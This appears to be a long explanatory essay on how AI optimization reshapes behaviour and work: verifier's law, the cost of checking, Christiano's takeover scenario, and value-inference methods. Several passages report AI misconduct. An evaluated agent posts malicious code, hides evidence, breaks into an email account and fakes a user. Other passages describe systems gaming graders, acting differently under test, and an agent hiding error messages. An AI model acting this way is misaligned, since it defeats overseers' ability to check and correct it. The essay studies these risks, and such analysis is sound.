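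People's behaviour can become more alike even if nobody gains from it. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) describes simulations in which recommenders were retrained on behaviour they had already influenced. This made users more similar without making the recommendations correspondingly more useful. So if a platform's users grow more alike, that doesn't prove its recommender had an incentive to cause the change.

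*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) explains that the question is hard to settle because field studies of real people are usually short and restricted by platforms, while longer simulations depend on assumptions about how people change. Neither the campaign experiment nor the music-player study measured whether a recommender makes individual people more predictable over several years.

### Reasons to leave things unmeasured

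An optimizer can gain from having more information about the world while people have less. An agent that hides its error messages still has the information that the installation failed, and it benefits because the user doesn't. New measurements can also lower a score. If the clinic traced the callers who gave up on its English-only menu and counted their waits, its average wait would rise. A booking agent scored on that average would gain by leaving those callers out of the records, even if it could easily find them.

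An optimizer also has to give something up to make other people or agents more predictable, possibly before it benefits. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) studied this with simulated agents in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*. In one task, a partner gave directions to a goal in a code that it kept changing unless the agent took a detour that passed near the partner. The researchers added a reward for keeping the partner's code stable. Agents with this reward learned to take the detour and became much better at reaching the goal. Agents trained with a rival algorithm that lacked the reward also learned the detour briefly, but they reached the goal less well while taking it and stopped.

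The same rival algorithm had stabilized another agent in an earlier experiment, described in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020). While chasing a moving target, it learned to trap the target near its own starting point, though it wasn't rewarded for stability itself. The trap directly improved its long-term score, but influencing the other agent brought no advantage in tasks where all of that agent's strategies suited the algorithm equally well.

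### Can language models read the world as it is?

Governments simplified what they governed partly because clerks couldn't process its full detail. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that language models weaken this reason for simplifying. They contrast *thin description*, such as a test score or click count, with *thick description*, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's term for an account with enough context to explain what an action means. A thumbs-up signals approval in Western cultures but is an insult in parts of the Middle East and Africa. A music service can count how often people play a song, but the count doesn't show whether they play it for the words or to help them work.

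Until recently, only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, so large institutions relied on numbers. Kommers and colleagues think language models could do part of this work for millions of cases. Their most concrete suggestion is to automate *qualitative coding*, which social scientists use to turn text into data. To study distress on social media, a researcher might write a paragraph describing how people use punctuation when they are enraged, then score each post from 0 to 3 by how well it fits the description. A language model could write a new scheme for each subject and apply it, while human coders check a sample.

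But that procedure still ends with a number from 0 to 3. A model could write a full page about each of the two patients who want the clinic's last slot on Friday, but the clinic would still have to rank the patients. The pages might improve that decision and give the patient who misses out a better explanation, but whoever wrote the scheme would have decided what counted. Kommers and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, that standardization might survive in a form that is harder to notice. They also raise the objection that making something readable can change it, by pressing people to fit the available categories, and warn that states could use the same tools for surveillance. They argue for a research programme and don't test whether models can produce reliable thick descriptions.

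Even a system that reads people perfectly might gain from making them more predictable. The coin-forecasting model already receives the only available clue, and its best-scoring version captures exactly how the coin responds to that clue. That version still scores better by pushing the odds from 75% to 76.7%, because the remaining uncertainty is chance, which better reading can't remove.

Wang and colleagues' experiments give mixed evidence on this. In two of the tasks, agents that could see the other agent's strategy directly did well without stabilizing it, which fits Kommers and colleagues' argument. In the task with the changing code, though, these agents still had to learn what each new code meant, so they did worse than agents that couldn't see the strategy but kept it stable.

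An optimizer that can interpret more context probably has less to gain, in many cases, from making people more predictable. If a model could use a patient's notes to predict her attendance with 95% confidence, influencing her could remove at most the small remaining error. The model could also treat an unusual patient well without first making her more typical. How much this helps will depend on whether behaviour is hard to predict because machines lack context or because people haven't yet decided what to do.

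### What the pressure requires

An optimizer gains by making people more predictable only if its objective rewards predictability, directly or indirectly. Designers sometimes reward it directly. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained agents to avoid surprise, and they learned to play Tetris and keep a simulated humanoid from falling. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added a small reward of this kind to a simulated energy-pricing system, and people's energy use in the simulation became steadier. More often the reward would be indirect, as it was for the recommender that got more engagement from users who chose less randomly. An objective that also counts the harm of changing people can remove the gain, as the penalty did in the recommender simulation.

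The horizon must be long enough for the benefits to outweigh the losses. The minimum was two weeks for the slow-moving coin and three steps for Bob. The agent doesn't have to look that far ahead if the people or programs that choose between agents do. A chatbot trained only on ratings of single answers has little chance to learn to make a user more predictable next month, but a company that picks chatbots by how long subscribers stay could unintentionally select for chatbots that do.

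The optimizer also needs power over the thing it predicts. A weather model has nothing to gain from forecasting rain more confidently, because the forecast doesn't affect the rain. Fybish and Susnjak describe *performative power* as a measure of how far a firm can steer people's behaviour with its predictions. A service that chooses most of what someone hears has far more of it than one of twenty apps they open occasionally. Using that power must also work better than the alternatives. If the clinic can find out who is coming by phoning patients the day before, the booking agent has less to gain by favouring patients who always turn up.

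Large recommenders plausibly meet all of these conditions to some degree, and assistants that talk to the same person for months may eventually meet them too. The pressure could also come from firms, which can rearrange their own work to suit an AI system that has no incentive to change anything.

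## Is work being reorganized around what AI can check?

Suppose the clinic wants an AI system to write follow-up letters to its patients. Nobody can quickly tell whether a letter is good, because that depends partly on what the patient does after reading it. A doctor could read every letter, but that would use up much of the time the system was supposed to save. Or the clinic could give its letters a fixed format with a list of required points, so that software can check them. The clinic would make this change because it wants to automate the job, and the system has no incentive to cause it.

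### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei explains why checkable work suits AI in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). His *verifier's law* says that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and he lists five properties that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
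2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. It is possible to check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

A sudoku takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. A diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

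Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, similarly argued in November 2025 that an AI system can practise a task only if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. Nobody can practise inventing diets this way, since a person who has spent ten years on one diet can't go back ten years and try another.

As evidence for the law, Wei points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would have trouble becoming popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy ones, and AI might have improved at hard-to-check tasks too without anyone measuring it.

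Essays fit the law poorly. Wei notes that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it, yet language models learned to write fluent essays early on, mainly by learning to predict the next word in human writing. That training required checking each predicted word, which is trivial, but not the finished essay. So AI can learn a hard-to-check task by imitation if there are enough examples. Checks matter more when developers want a system to do better than its examples, as with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for improved solutions to problems such as fitting 11 equal hexagons into the smallest possible hexagon.

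### Making a task checkable

Some tasks become easier to check with preparation. Anyone with an answer key can mark a maths competition, and a programmer with a good set of tests doesn't have to read every line of code. This preparation is worthwhile because training involves so many attempts. If an expert needs half an hour to judge one of the clinic's letters, judging 10,000 would take her 5,000 hours. If she can instead spend 100 hours writing checks that software applies, she saves 4,900 hours.

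To train an agent with reinforcement learning, developers put the task and its checks into a *training environment*, a simulated workplace where the agent can try something, get a score and start again. For the booking agent, this might be a copy of the clinic's software, some invented patients and a script that checks the calendar afterwards. Wei says that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to build such an environment.

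There is no single correct way to write a letter to a patient, but an expert can write a *rubric*, a list of specific points that another language model can look for. The rubric for a letter to a diabetic patient might award 3 points for describing the signs of low blood sugar and 2 for saying when to call the clinic, and deduct 5 for a wrong dose. A letter could score full marks even if it frightened the patient so much that she stopped reading. The expert could add an item on tone, but would first have to know how patients react.

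A rubric covers more of what matters than one overall number, and it can include qualities that software tests miss, such as the readability METR's maintainers wanted. But it is still a proxy, and it leaves out anything the expert didn't think to list.

### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds an economic model around the cost of checking. For each task, a firm compares two costs:

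cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The time in the second equation can range from milliseconds, for some programming errors, to years, for an investor waiting to find out whether a start-up was worth funding. The model counts the whole wait as a cost, even if reading the proposal takes only an hour, because someone has to answer for the decision until the outcome is known. An experienced checker costs less in this equation because she can often tell early how a decision will turn out.

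An agent is worth using if it costs less than a worker's wage. Verification is affordable if it costs less than the firm's budget for it, which depends on how much a failure would hurt the firm. These two comparisons divide work into four zones, shown here with examples from the clinic:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | *Safe industrial zone*: filling a routine slot, which anyone can check on the calendar | *Runaway risk zone*: advising patients how long they can safely wait, when the harm may take years to appear |
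| **Expensive to automate** | *Human artisan zone*: taking blood, when the laboratory soon reports whether the sample is usable | *Pure tacit zone*: winning the trust of someone who avoids doctors |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 30 are in the safe industrial zone, where AI is cheaper and people can afford to verify the work. Another 20 are in the runaway risk zone, where AI is cheaper but verification is too expensive, and 25 are in each of the other two zones. AI is then cheaper for 50 tasks and people can afford to verify 55, so the gap is −5 percentage points, even though agents could be doing 20 tasks that nobody checks.

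Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the gap can be negative and that the real danger comes from the runaway risk zone. But their equation for how far agents drift from what people intend uses the gap, with negative values set to zero. In this example, it would predict that agents with even a little human oversight become perfectly aligned in the long run, despite the 20 unchecked tasks. The gap is a better guide when AI is more capable. If AI could do all 100 tasks cheaply and people could still verify only 55, the gap would equal the number of unchecked tasks, 45.

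### What the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues derive from these equations that enough computing power eventually makes every task cheap to automate, but doesn't by itself make more tasks affordable to verify. They also derive a decline in expertise, which they call the *missing junior loop*. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so if AI does that work instead, fewer people learn enough to check it. Suppose people spend half their time on routine work and a tenth on deliberate practice, and AI cuts routine work to a fifth of their time. In the simplest version of the model, their experience eventually halves, and verifying anything costs twice as much.

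These conclusions follow almost directly from the model's assumptions. Computing power appears in the equation for the cost of automation but not in the one for verification, so as computing power grows, automation must become cheaper relative to verification. The model also assumes that human work shrinks as AI takes on more tasks. Catalini and colleagues haven't calibrated the model to data, so it can't predict how quickly these changes will happen or how large the gap between the two costs will get.

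The model counts a task as measurable for an agent if the agent can do it for less than a worker's wage, so the claim that AI automates measurable tasks is true by definition. Testing the claim would require a separate measure of how easy a task is to check.

More experience could make an expert's checks cheaper or more expensive. The simple model holds the wage fixed, so checks get cheaper as experience grows. But if an expert with twice the experience works twice as fast and can charge four times as much per hour, her checks cost twice as much. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to then pay for expert checks mainly where failure would cost the firm itself a lot, as in healthcare, finance and defence. A firm may skip the check where the harm falls on other people and the law doesn't make the firm pay for it. In the model, stricter liability therefore increases the share of work that somebody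 verifies.

### Experts who train their replacements

An expert who corrects an AI system also produces an example of how to do the work properly. When a lawyer marks up a contract or a programmer reviews code, the employer can train the next system on the result. Catalini and colleagues call this the *codifier's curse*. Experts are valuable because they can handle unusual cases, but each case they resolve and record can make the next system slightly better at handling similar ones.

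They compare the experts' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose 1,000 tax advisers can each sell their worked examples to an AI company for $50,000, and each sale lowers every adviser's future income by $200. Whatever the others do, selling leaves an adviser $49,800 better off. But if all of them sell, each gains $50,000 and loses $200,000. Refusing to sell would do more to protect experts' income if only a few specialists had the knowledge, or if the profession could agree on terms.

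The speed of this process depends on what Catalini and colleagues call the *capture rate*, how efficiently digital systems record human work. An employer can increase it by recording more of what staff do. For example, the clinic might log each time its receptionist overrules the booking agent. The log would show that she moved an elderly man's appointment to Tuesday, but not why, which is that his daughter can drive him only on Tuesdays. To teach the agent her reasons, the clinic might make her choose one from a menu whenever she overrules it. Her job would then include describing her decisions in terms the software can use, and she might start to favour decisions that fit the menu.

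Catalini and colleagues say, without figures, that expert judgment of this kind is the main target of the enormous investments in AI. The incentive to collect this judgment is clear, but the equation for the codifier's curse assumes that each hour of expert checking adds a fixed amount to machine knowledge. If much of an expert's skill never shows up in her corrections, as with the receptionist, machines will learn from her more slowly than the model implies.

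### Does checkability predict who loses work?

Economists have usually explained automation's effects by skill, with computers favouring educated workers, or by routine, with computers replacing people whose tasks follow explicit rules. Catalini and colleagues predict *measurability-biased technical change*, in which pay falls for work that machines can measure, however much training it takes, and rises for work they can't measure or for people willing to take responsibility for what machines produce. A highly trained specialist whose answers are clearly right or wrong could then lose more than a care worker whose kindness is hard to score.

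They cite two studies of jobs that fit this picture. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in 2025 that, in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated where people mostly used AI to replace work, while employment was stable or growing where they used it to support their own judgment. Hui and colleagues found in 2024 that demand for freelance writing and coding had dropped.

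These findings suggest that firms are changing whom they hire, but they don't show that checkability is the reason. The employment study compares ways of using AI, not how hard its output is to check. Firms might be replacing junior staff because their tasks are simpler, or because AI was trained on more examples of those tasks. Freelance writing is evidence against the checkability explanation, if essays are as slow to check as Wei thinks. A better test would compare jobs that require similar skill and follow similar routines but differ in how long it takes to tell good work from bad.

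Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, reports that companies have mostly adopted AI for work they can check quickly, such as summarizing text, generating images and writing code. An image can be checked at a glance, but a summary is quick to check only for someone who has already read the original, and most people ask for a summary to avoid reading it. AI may instead have spread where people are willing to accept mistakes or don't check at all. Murray adds that companies often release AI-written code even when they have more of it than anyone can review.

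The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity by less than 0.53% over ten years, partly because many tasks have no objective measure of success for AI to learn from. In his account, AI mostly fails to take over such tasks. Catalini and colleagues are more worried that firms will hand them over anyway, because AI's work looks good on the measures they have.

### "You get what you measure"

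Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, described where this might lead in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first part of the essay, "You get what you measure", contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People can pursue an easily measured, short-term goal by trial and error. To pursue a goal that is hard to measure, they have to understand what they are doing and why it should work.
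2. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, because a system can try huge numbers of strategies. It helps less with goals that are hard to measure.
3. Companies and governments will therefore give AI systems measurable proxies for what they want. Those that hold back will fall behind.
4. Under enough optimization, the proxies will stop matching what people want.
5. People will repair the proxies for a while. Eventually the repairs will become too complicated for human reasoning, and the AI systems that take them over will pursue measurable goals as well.

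So people gradually lose the ability to steer society, possibly without agreeing that something has gone wrong. Christiano illustrates the first premise with an election. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. But someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no quick result to learn from. Likewise, police can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it.

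The fifth premise is crucial because if people could keep repairing the proxies, the fourth would describe a nuisance rather than a loss of control. In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by click-maximizing systems. He therefore expected the world to end up either largely repaired or almost entirely out of human control. Christiano had said earlier in the discussion that he thought people would probably solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He was describing what would happen if they didn't, and he conceded that this stage might be brief.

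### Would people notice?

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that people usually notice when a new tool is solving the wrong problem. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a fast way to find the best solution to problems with linear constraints. He later used it to plan his own diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. When it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, he took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly. Since then, according to the critique, people have mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, and have kept caring about love and justice even though no algorithm can calculate them.

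Dantzig, however, could read the menu before eating anything, and anyone could see that 500 gallons of vinegar was wrong. In a more recent case, OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, as the critique would predict. But the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs accurately, so a hospital could not have seen from its normal results that it was passing over sick Black patients. Researchers needed separate health records to find that out.

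According to the critique, there was also no clear sign of Christiano's scenario by the end of the 2010s, when machine learning was already in wide use. A further objection was to singling out measurement, since deep learning was also weak when data were scarce or when it had to work out cause and effect, and one could tell a story of disaster about those weaknesses too.

Measurement is worth singling out partly because it affects whether people find out about the other weaknesses. A firm whose model has too little data will usually see bad results and can collect more. If its measure of success is wrong, the results may look excellent, and the firm has no reason to look further. This explains why bad measures might survive longer than other faults, but it doesn't make Christiano's outcome likely.

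### From a bad proxy to a permanent one

Even a bad proxy does limited harm if people can replace it later. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) suggests five mechanisms that could make a bad proxy permanent. Competitors may have to use harmful systems to keep up with one another. Those who profit may block regulation, and Clarke notes that Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019. People may honestly disagree about whether things are getting worse, since wealth and most other things that are easy to measure will be rising. Society may come to depend on the systems so heavily that it can't switch them off. Finally, the systems may resist being changed.

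Clarke compares this with the British colonization of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. By the time the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war, the Māori had lost much of their control over their own future.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah liked that comparison but questioned another of Clarke's examples, that police departments keep using biased prediction software because it is cheap and helps them meet their crime targets. Shah wasn't sure that people would reject the software, even after careful thought, if the alternative were more crime, higher costs and human bias. Clarke agreed that they might not, but added that adopting an algorithm could still entrench it, or set a precedent for using more powerful and harmful ones.

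### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he is worried about training because developers reward AI systems for high scores, not for real help, and the systems are learning to game the grading. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also said systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting to what they think the evaluator wants.

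His main example came from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field reports it, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainers got in its way, it hid the evidence, broke into a maintainer's email and created a fake user to argue that the request was reasonable.

A takeover is closer to the second part of the 2019 essay than to "You get what you measure". There, Christiano argues that a system that seeks influence will also score well in training, because that is how it gains influence. Better measures might not remove such a system, since it would try to score well on those too. The warning is therefore weak evidence for the slower story, in which proxies drift without anyone quite noticing. One agent's behaviour in one evaluation also can't show how common such behaviour is. But the example is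 relevant to work that firms have organized around human approval. If an agent can get its work approved by deceiving the person who checks it, it can optimize for passing the check.

### When AI checks AI

Firms could get around the shortage of human checkers by having AI do the checking too. Catalini and colleagues include this option in a fuller version of their model, where the cost of verification falls as computing power grows, just as the cost of automation does, and the measured gap closes. They still expect a bad outcome because they assume that an agent and a checker trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and that this makes agents drift from people's intentions much faster.

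Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 letters for the clinic and 100 contain a serious error. A second system that catches 80% of errors leaves 20. If a third catches 80% of what the second missed, 4 remain. But if the third misses the same errors as the second, all 20 remain, and the clinic has paid for a check that only increased its confidence in the letters.

Even then, 20 bad letters are better than 100. Shared blind spots make AI checking less useful than it appears, but they don't by themselves make it worse than no checking. It could still do net harm if the clinic automates more because it trusts the checker. If it sends more than five times as many letters, more than 100 bad ones will reach patients. Whether AI checking helps overall depends on how often the two systems fail together and how firms respond to the checking. Catalini and colleagues assume a large penalty for shared errors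 without estimating it.

Some fields have checkers that don't need to share the agent's habits, such as proof checkers in mathematics. For work like the clinic's letters, developers can improve the AI graders. Christiano expects this to help for the next few generations of models, according to the interview summary in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, but he thinks no current method has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

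A simpler way for the clinic to look for errors that both systems miss is to have a doctor read some of the approved letters. With 20 bad letters among the 920 approved, a doctor who read 50 at random would find about one on average, and about a third of the time she would find none.

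## Can an agent infer values that nobody stated?

When the clinic's doctor finds a bad letter, she can write a rule against that mistake, but some patients may already have received letters with the same mistake. An agent could avoid more of these mistakes if it could work out what people care about before anyone writes it down. It might find clues in the objective, in how people have arranged their surroundings, or in what they do while it watches.

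### Treating the objective as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written objective as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes the objective with only dirt and grass in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which the objective doesn't penalize, and if it follows the objective literally, it drives into the lava.

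Their method assumes that Alice probably wrote an objective that works well in the places she had in mind:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ e^(βV)

Here w is the list of weights that Alice's true objective gives to features such as grass and lava, and w̃ is the list she wrote down. V is how good the robot's behaviour in those places would be, judged by w, if it followed w̃. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives. The robot then applies Bayes' rule, which also takes account of how plausible each w was beforehand:

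P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

If Alice actually liked having the robot on the grass, an objective that kept it off would have worked badly, so the robot concludes that she probably doesn't. But there was no lava in the places she considered, so V is the same whether she would love lava or hate it, and the robot learns nothing about lava from her leaving it out.

A robot that doesn't know what lava is worth still has to choose a route. Suppose one route takes six steps and crosses a square of lava, while another takes ten steps and avoids it. Each step loses 1 point, and the lava might be worth −20, 0 or +20 points, with equal probability. The lava is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximizes its expected score takes the short route, for −6 points instead of −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot compare worst cases instead. The short route could score −26, while the long one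 always scores −10, so the robot goes around the lava.

In their simulations, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava covered 5% of the test maps. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. When two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, the robot avoided it by heading for a target that both detected. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square and no lava indicator, but it still mostly avoided lava. When software first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse, partly because the software could label lava as a target. The clinic could cause a similar problem by sorting patients' notes into a few categories before its agent reads them.

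This kind of caution would also make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a square holding a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask their designers about such cases.

The robot also can't learn a value that none of its hypotheses can express. If it describes terrain only by the amounts of red, green and blue in an image, and considers only weighted sums of those amounts, probably no set of weights comes close to what Alice wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the robot can consider more objectives than the designer can write, but someone still has to supply that wider set and say how plausible each objective is. If the clinic's agent considered only objectives made of filled slots and waiting times, no evidence could teach it to value a patient's relationship with her doctor.

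### Learning from an unbroken vase

People leave evidence of what they want in the places where they live and work. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice sends a household robot to a door across a room and forgets to mention the vase in the way. But she has been using the room for some time and the vase is intact, which would be surprising if she didn't care about it.

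To make this precise, let s₀ be the state of the room when the robot arrives and θ a guess about what Alice values. The robot adds up the probabilities of every past that could have led to this state:

P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(past | θ) over all pasts that end in s₀

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely. It calculates the probability of each past by assuming that Alice usually, but not always, chose actions that served her values.

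Suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times without breaking the vase, and half of the shortest routes go over it. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance that it survived would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If she always avoided it, the chance would be 1. So if the robot starts out treating the two explanations as equally likely, the odds that she cares are now about 1,000 to 1. After a single crossing, they would be only 2 to 1.

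Actions that leave no trace provide no such evidence. In this room, walking on the carpet doesn't change it, so the robot can't tell whether Alice minds. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes the opposite case, where a carpet next to a paved path is still pristine. People must have been walking around it, so the robot should too.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in six small simulated tasks. It succeeded in five, while following the written objective alone succeeded in one. In one task the written objective was blank, but two apples were in a basket near some apple trees, and the robot inferred that it should pick more. In another, a toy train was running and one of its two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it used the second battery. A general penalty for side effects would have discouraged this.

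The robot failed when the vase stood somewhere Alice had no reason to go. The vase would then be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase. It avoided this mistake when it wasn't told where Alice had started, because it then considered pasts in which she might have passed the vase. The robot also needs a reasonable estimate of how long she has been there. If it assumes she had 100 chances to pick apples and she picked two, it will conclude that she hardly wants them.

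These robots had exact models of how their worlds worked, and the researchers had listed the relevant features by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced some of this information with models trained to work backwards from a state to the actions that probably led to it. Given a single state from a skilled performance, the algorithm reproduced particular skills in simulated robots.

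### Whose wishes does the world show?

A person with no power over a place is in the same position as Alice with the distant vase, because the place looks the same whatever that person wants. Suppose a robot arrives in one of the Prussian spruce forests. The rows of spruce are strong evidence that somebody wanted timber, but they contain almost no information about what the peasants wanted, because the crown would have planted them whether or not the peasants wanted oaks.

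A robot that treats the forest as something everyone shaped together would make the further mistake of concluding that the peasants preferred spruce. Similarly, an agent at the clinic could take the English-only phone menu as a sign that patients are happy with it. Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the environment as the work of several people with different goals. To do this well, the agent would also need to know who could change what, and it may lack that information about the same people whose wishes it doesn't know.

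Some things people value don't result from anyone's efforts. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which exists in spite of what people do, so their method would not infer that anybody wants it. They consider this limitation unimportant for household robots but potentially serious for more capable systems.

Inferred preferences also tend to favour keeping things as they are, which can conflict with the robot's task. Shah and colleagues added the inferred objective to the written one and adjusted the balance between them, but they thought it might be better for the robot to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

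### Asking and watching

In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the game formally. At each step the person and the robot both act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the robot's action, and θ describes what the person wants. The robot does best by raising a score that it can't calculate without learning more about θ.

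Suppose the clinic's agent has to choose between booking a patient with her usual doctor next week and booking her with a doctor she doesn't know tomorrow. The right choice is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth 2, but being asked annoys her enough to subtract 1 point. If the agent thinks each preference is equally likely, guessing earns 6 points on average and asking earns 9. If it is already 95% sure, guessing earns 9.6 on average, so it shouldn't ask. The agent should ask whenever it is less than 87.5% sure. The original booking agent had no reason to ask, because nothing she said about doctors could change its score.

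Watching her is useful for the same reason. If she cancels an early appointment to wait for her own doctor, the agent learns something about θ. A patient who knows this might also act to teach the agent, for example by asking for her doctor by name even when any doctor would do that day. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that in the best strategies, the person chooses informative actions and the robot interprets them as deliberate signals.

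Finding those strategies requires so much computation that early experiments were tiny. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most had about ten possible goals or fewer, often in grid worlds where the person wanted something like lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* used a Minecraft-like building game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* gives an exact solution for assistance games in which one step is enough to settle the robot's uncertainty.

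*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) shows that when a person and an assistant interact repeatedly, efficient learning methods can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This limit applies to the hardest cases, and everyday ones may be much easier.

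In an assistance game, the agent infers what people want from their actions, so it can't learn from people whose actions it can't observe, such as the callers who hung up on the clinic's menu. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that when the game includes several people, some may gain by misrepresenting what they want. An agent that is certain of the wrong values also has no reason to ask anyone.

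### One behaviour, many explanations

A patient books three appointments in a row and misses them all. She may want to see the doctor but keep forgetting, or she may be booking only to please her daughter. An agent meant to help her needs to know which is true, because it should send her reminders in the first case and leave her alone in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They split a person into a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. The agent sees only the result, her behaviour π:

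p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because this holds even if the agent already knows what the person would do in every situation. If the agent assumes nothing about the person's planner, then whatever it does, it could be wrong by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake.

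Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot infer the patient's values by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour, as scientists usually do when too many explanations fit. One very simple explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, including missing her appointments. Another is that she wants nothing and acts as she does regardless. Both describe only her behaviour, so they are simpler than a sensible explanation, which must also separate her wishes from her forgetfulness.

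Another possible explanation is that she wants the exact opposite of what she seems to want, but plans so badly that she always gets the reverse of her goal. This differs from the sensible explanation by little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. But an agent that accepted the reversed explanation would work to keep her ill.

To rule out such explanations, designers have to make assumptions about how people's actions relate to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't establish them. The earlier methods already make some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume β is positive, meaning that Alice tends to write objectives that produce what she wants. If β were negative, the same formula would make the robot conclude that she wanted the opposite. Shah and colleagues likewise assume that Alice usually chooses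 the better action.

People seem able to infer unstated values, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement as a sign that humans share normative assumptions. A language model trained on people's writing has learned from a huge number of such judgments, so it probably picks up many of the same assumptions. That could let it reject, without a programmer's help, the mirror-image theory that people want the opposite of what they pursue. But it would also pick up common misjudgments, such as assuming that a patient who can't afford the bus doesn't care about her health.

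### Can language models fill the gaps?

Language models have general knowledge of what people care about, so a programmer doesn't need to list things like vases. In 2026 several groups tested whether agents built on such models use that knowledge to respect limits that a request doesn't state.

*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 110 office tasks in simulated companies. In one, a manager asks for a meeting with an employee who is about to go on a formal improvement plan. The agent should book it without putting the reason on the company-wide calendar. Each agent tried every task five times and could either do the job safely or stop and ask. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was safe all five times on 72.7% of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%.

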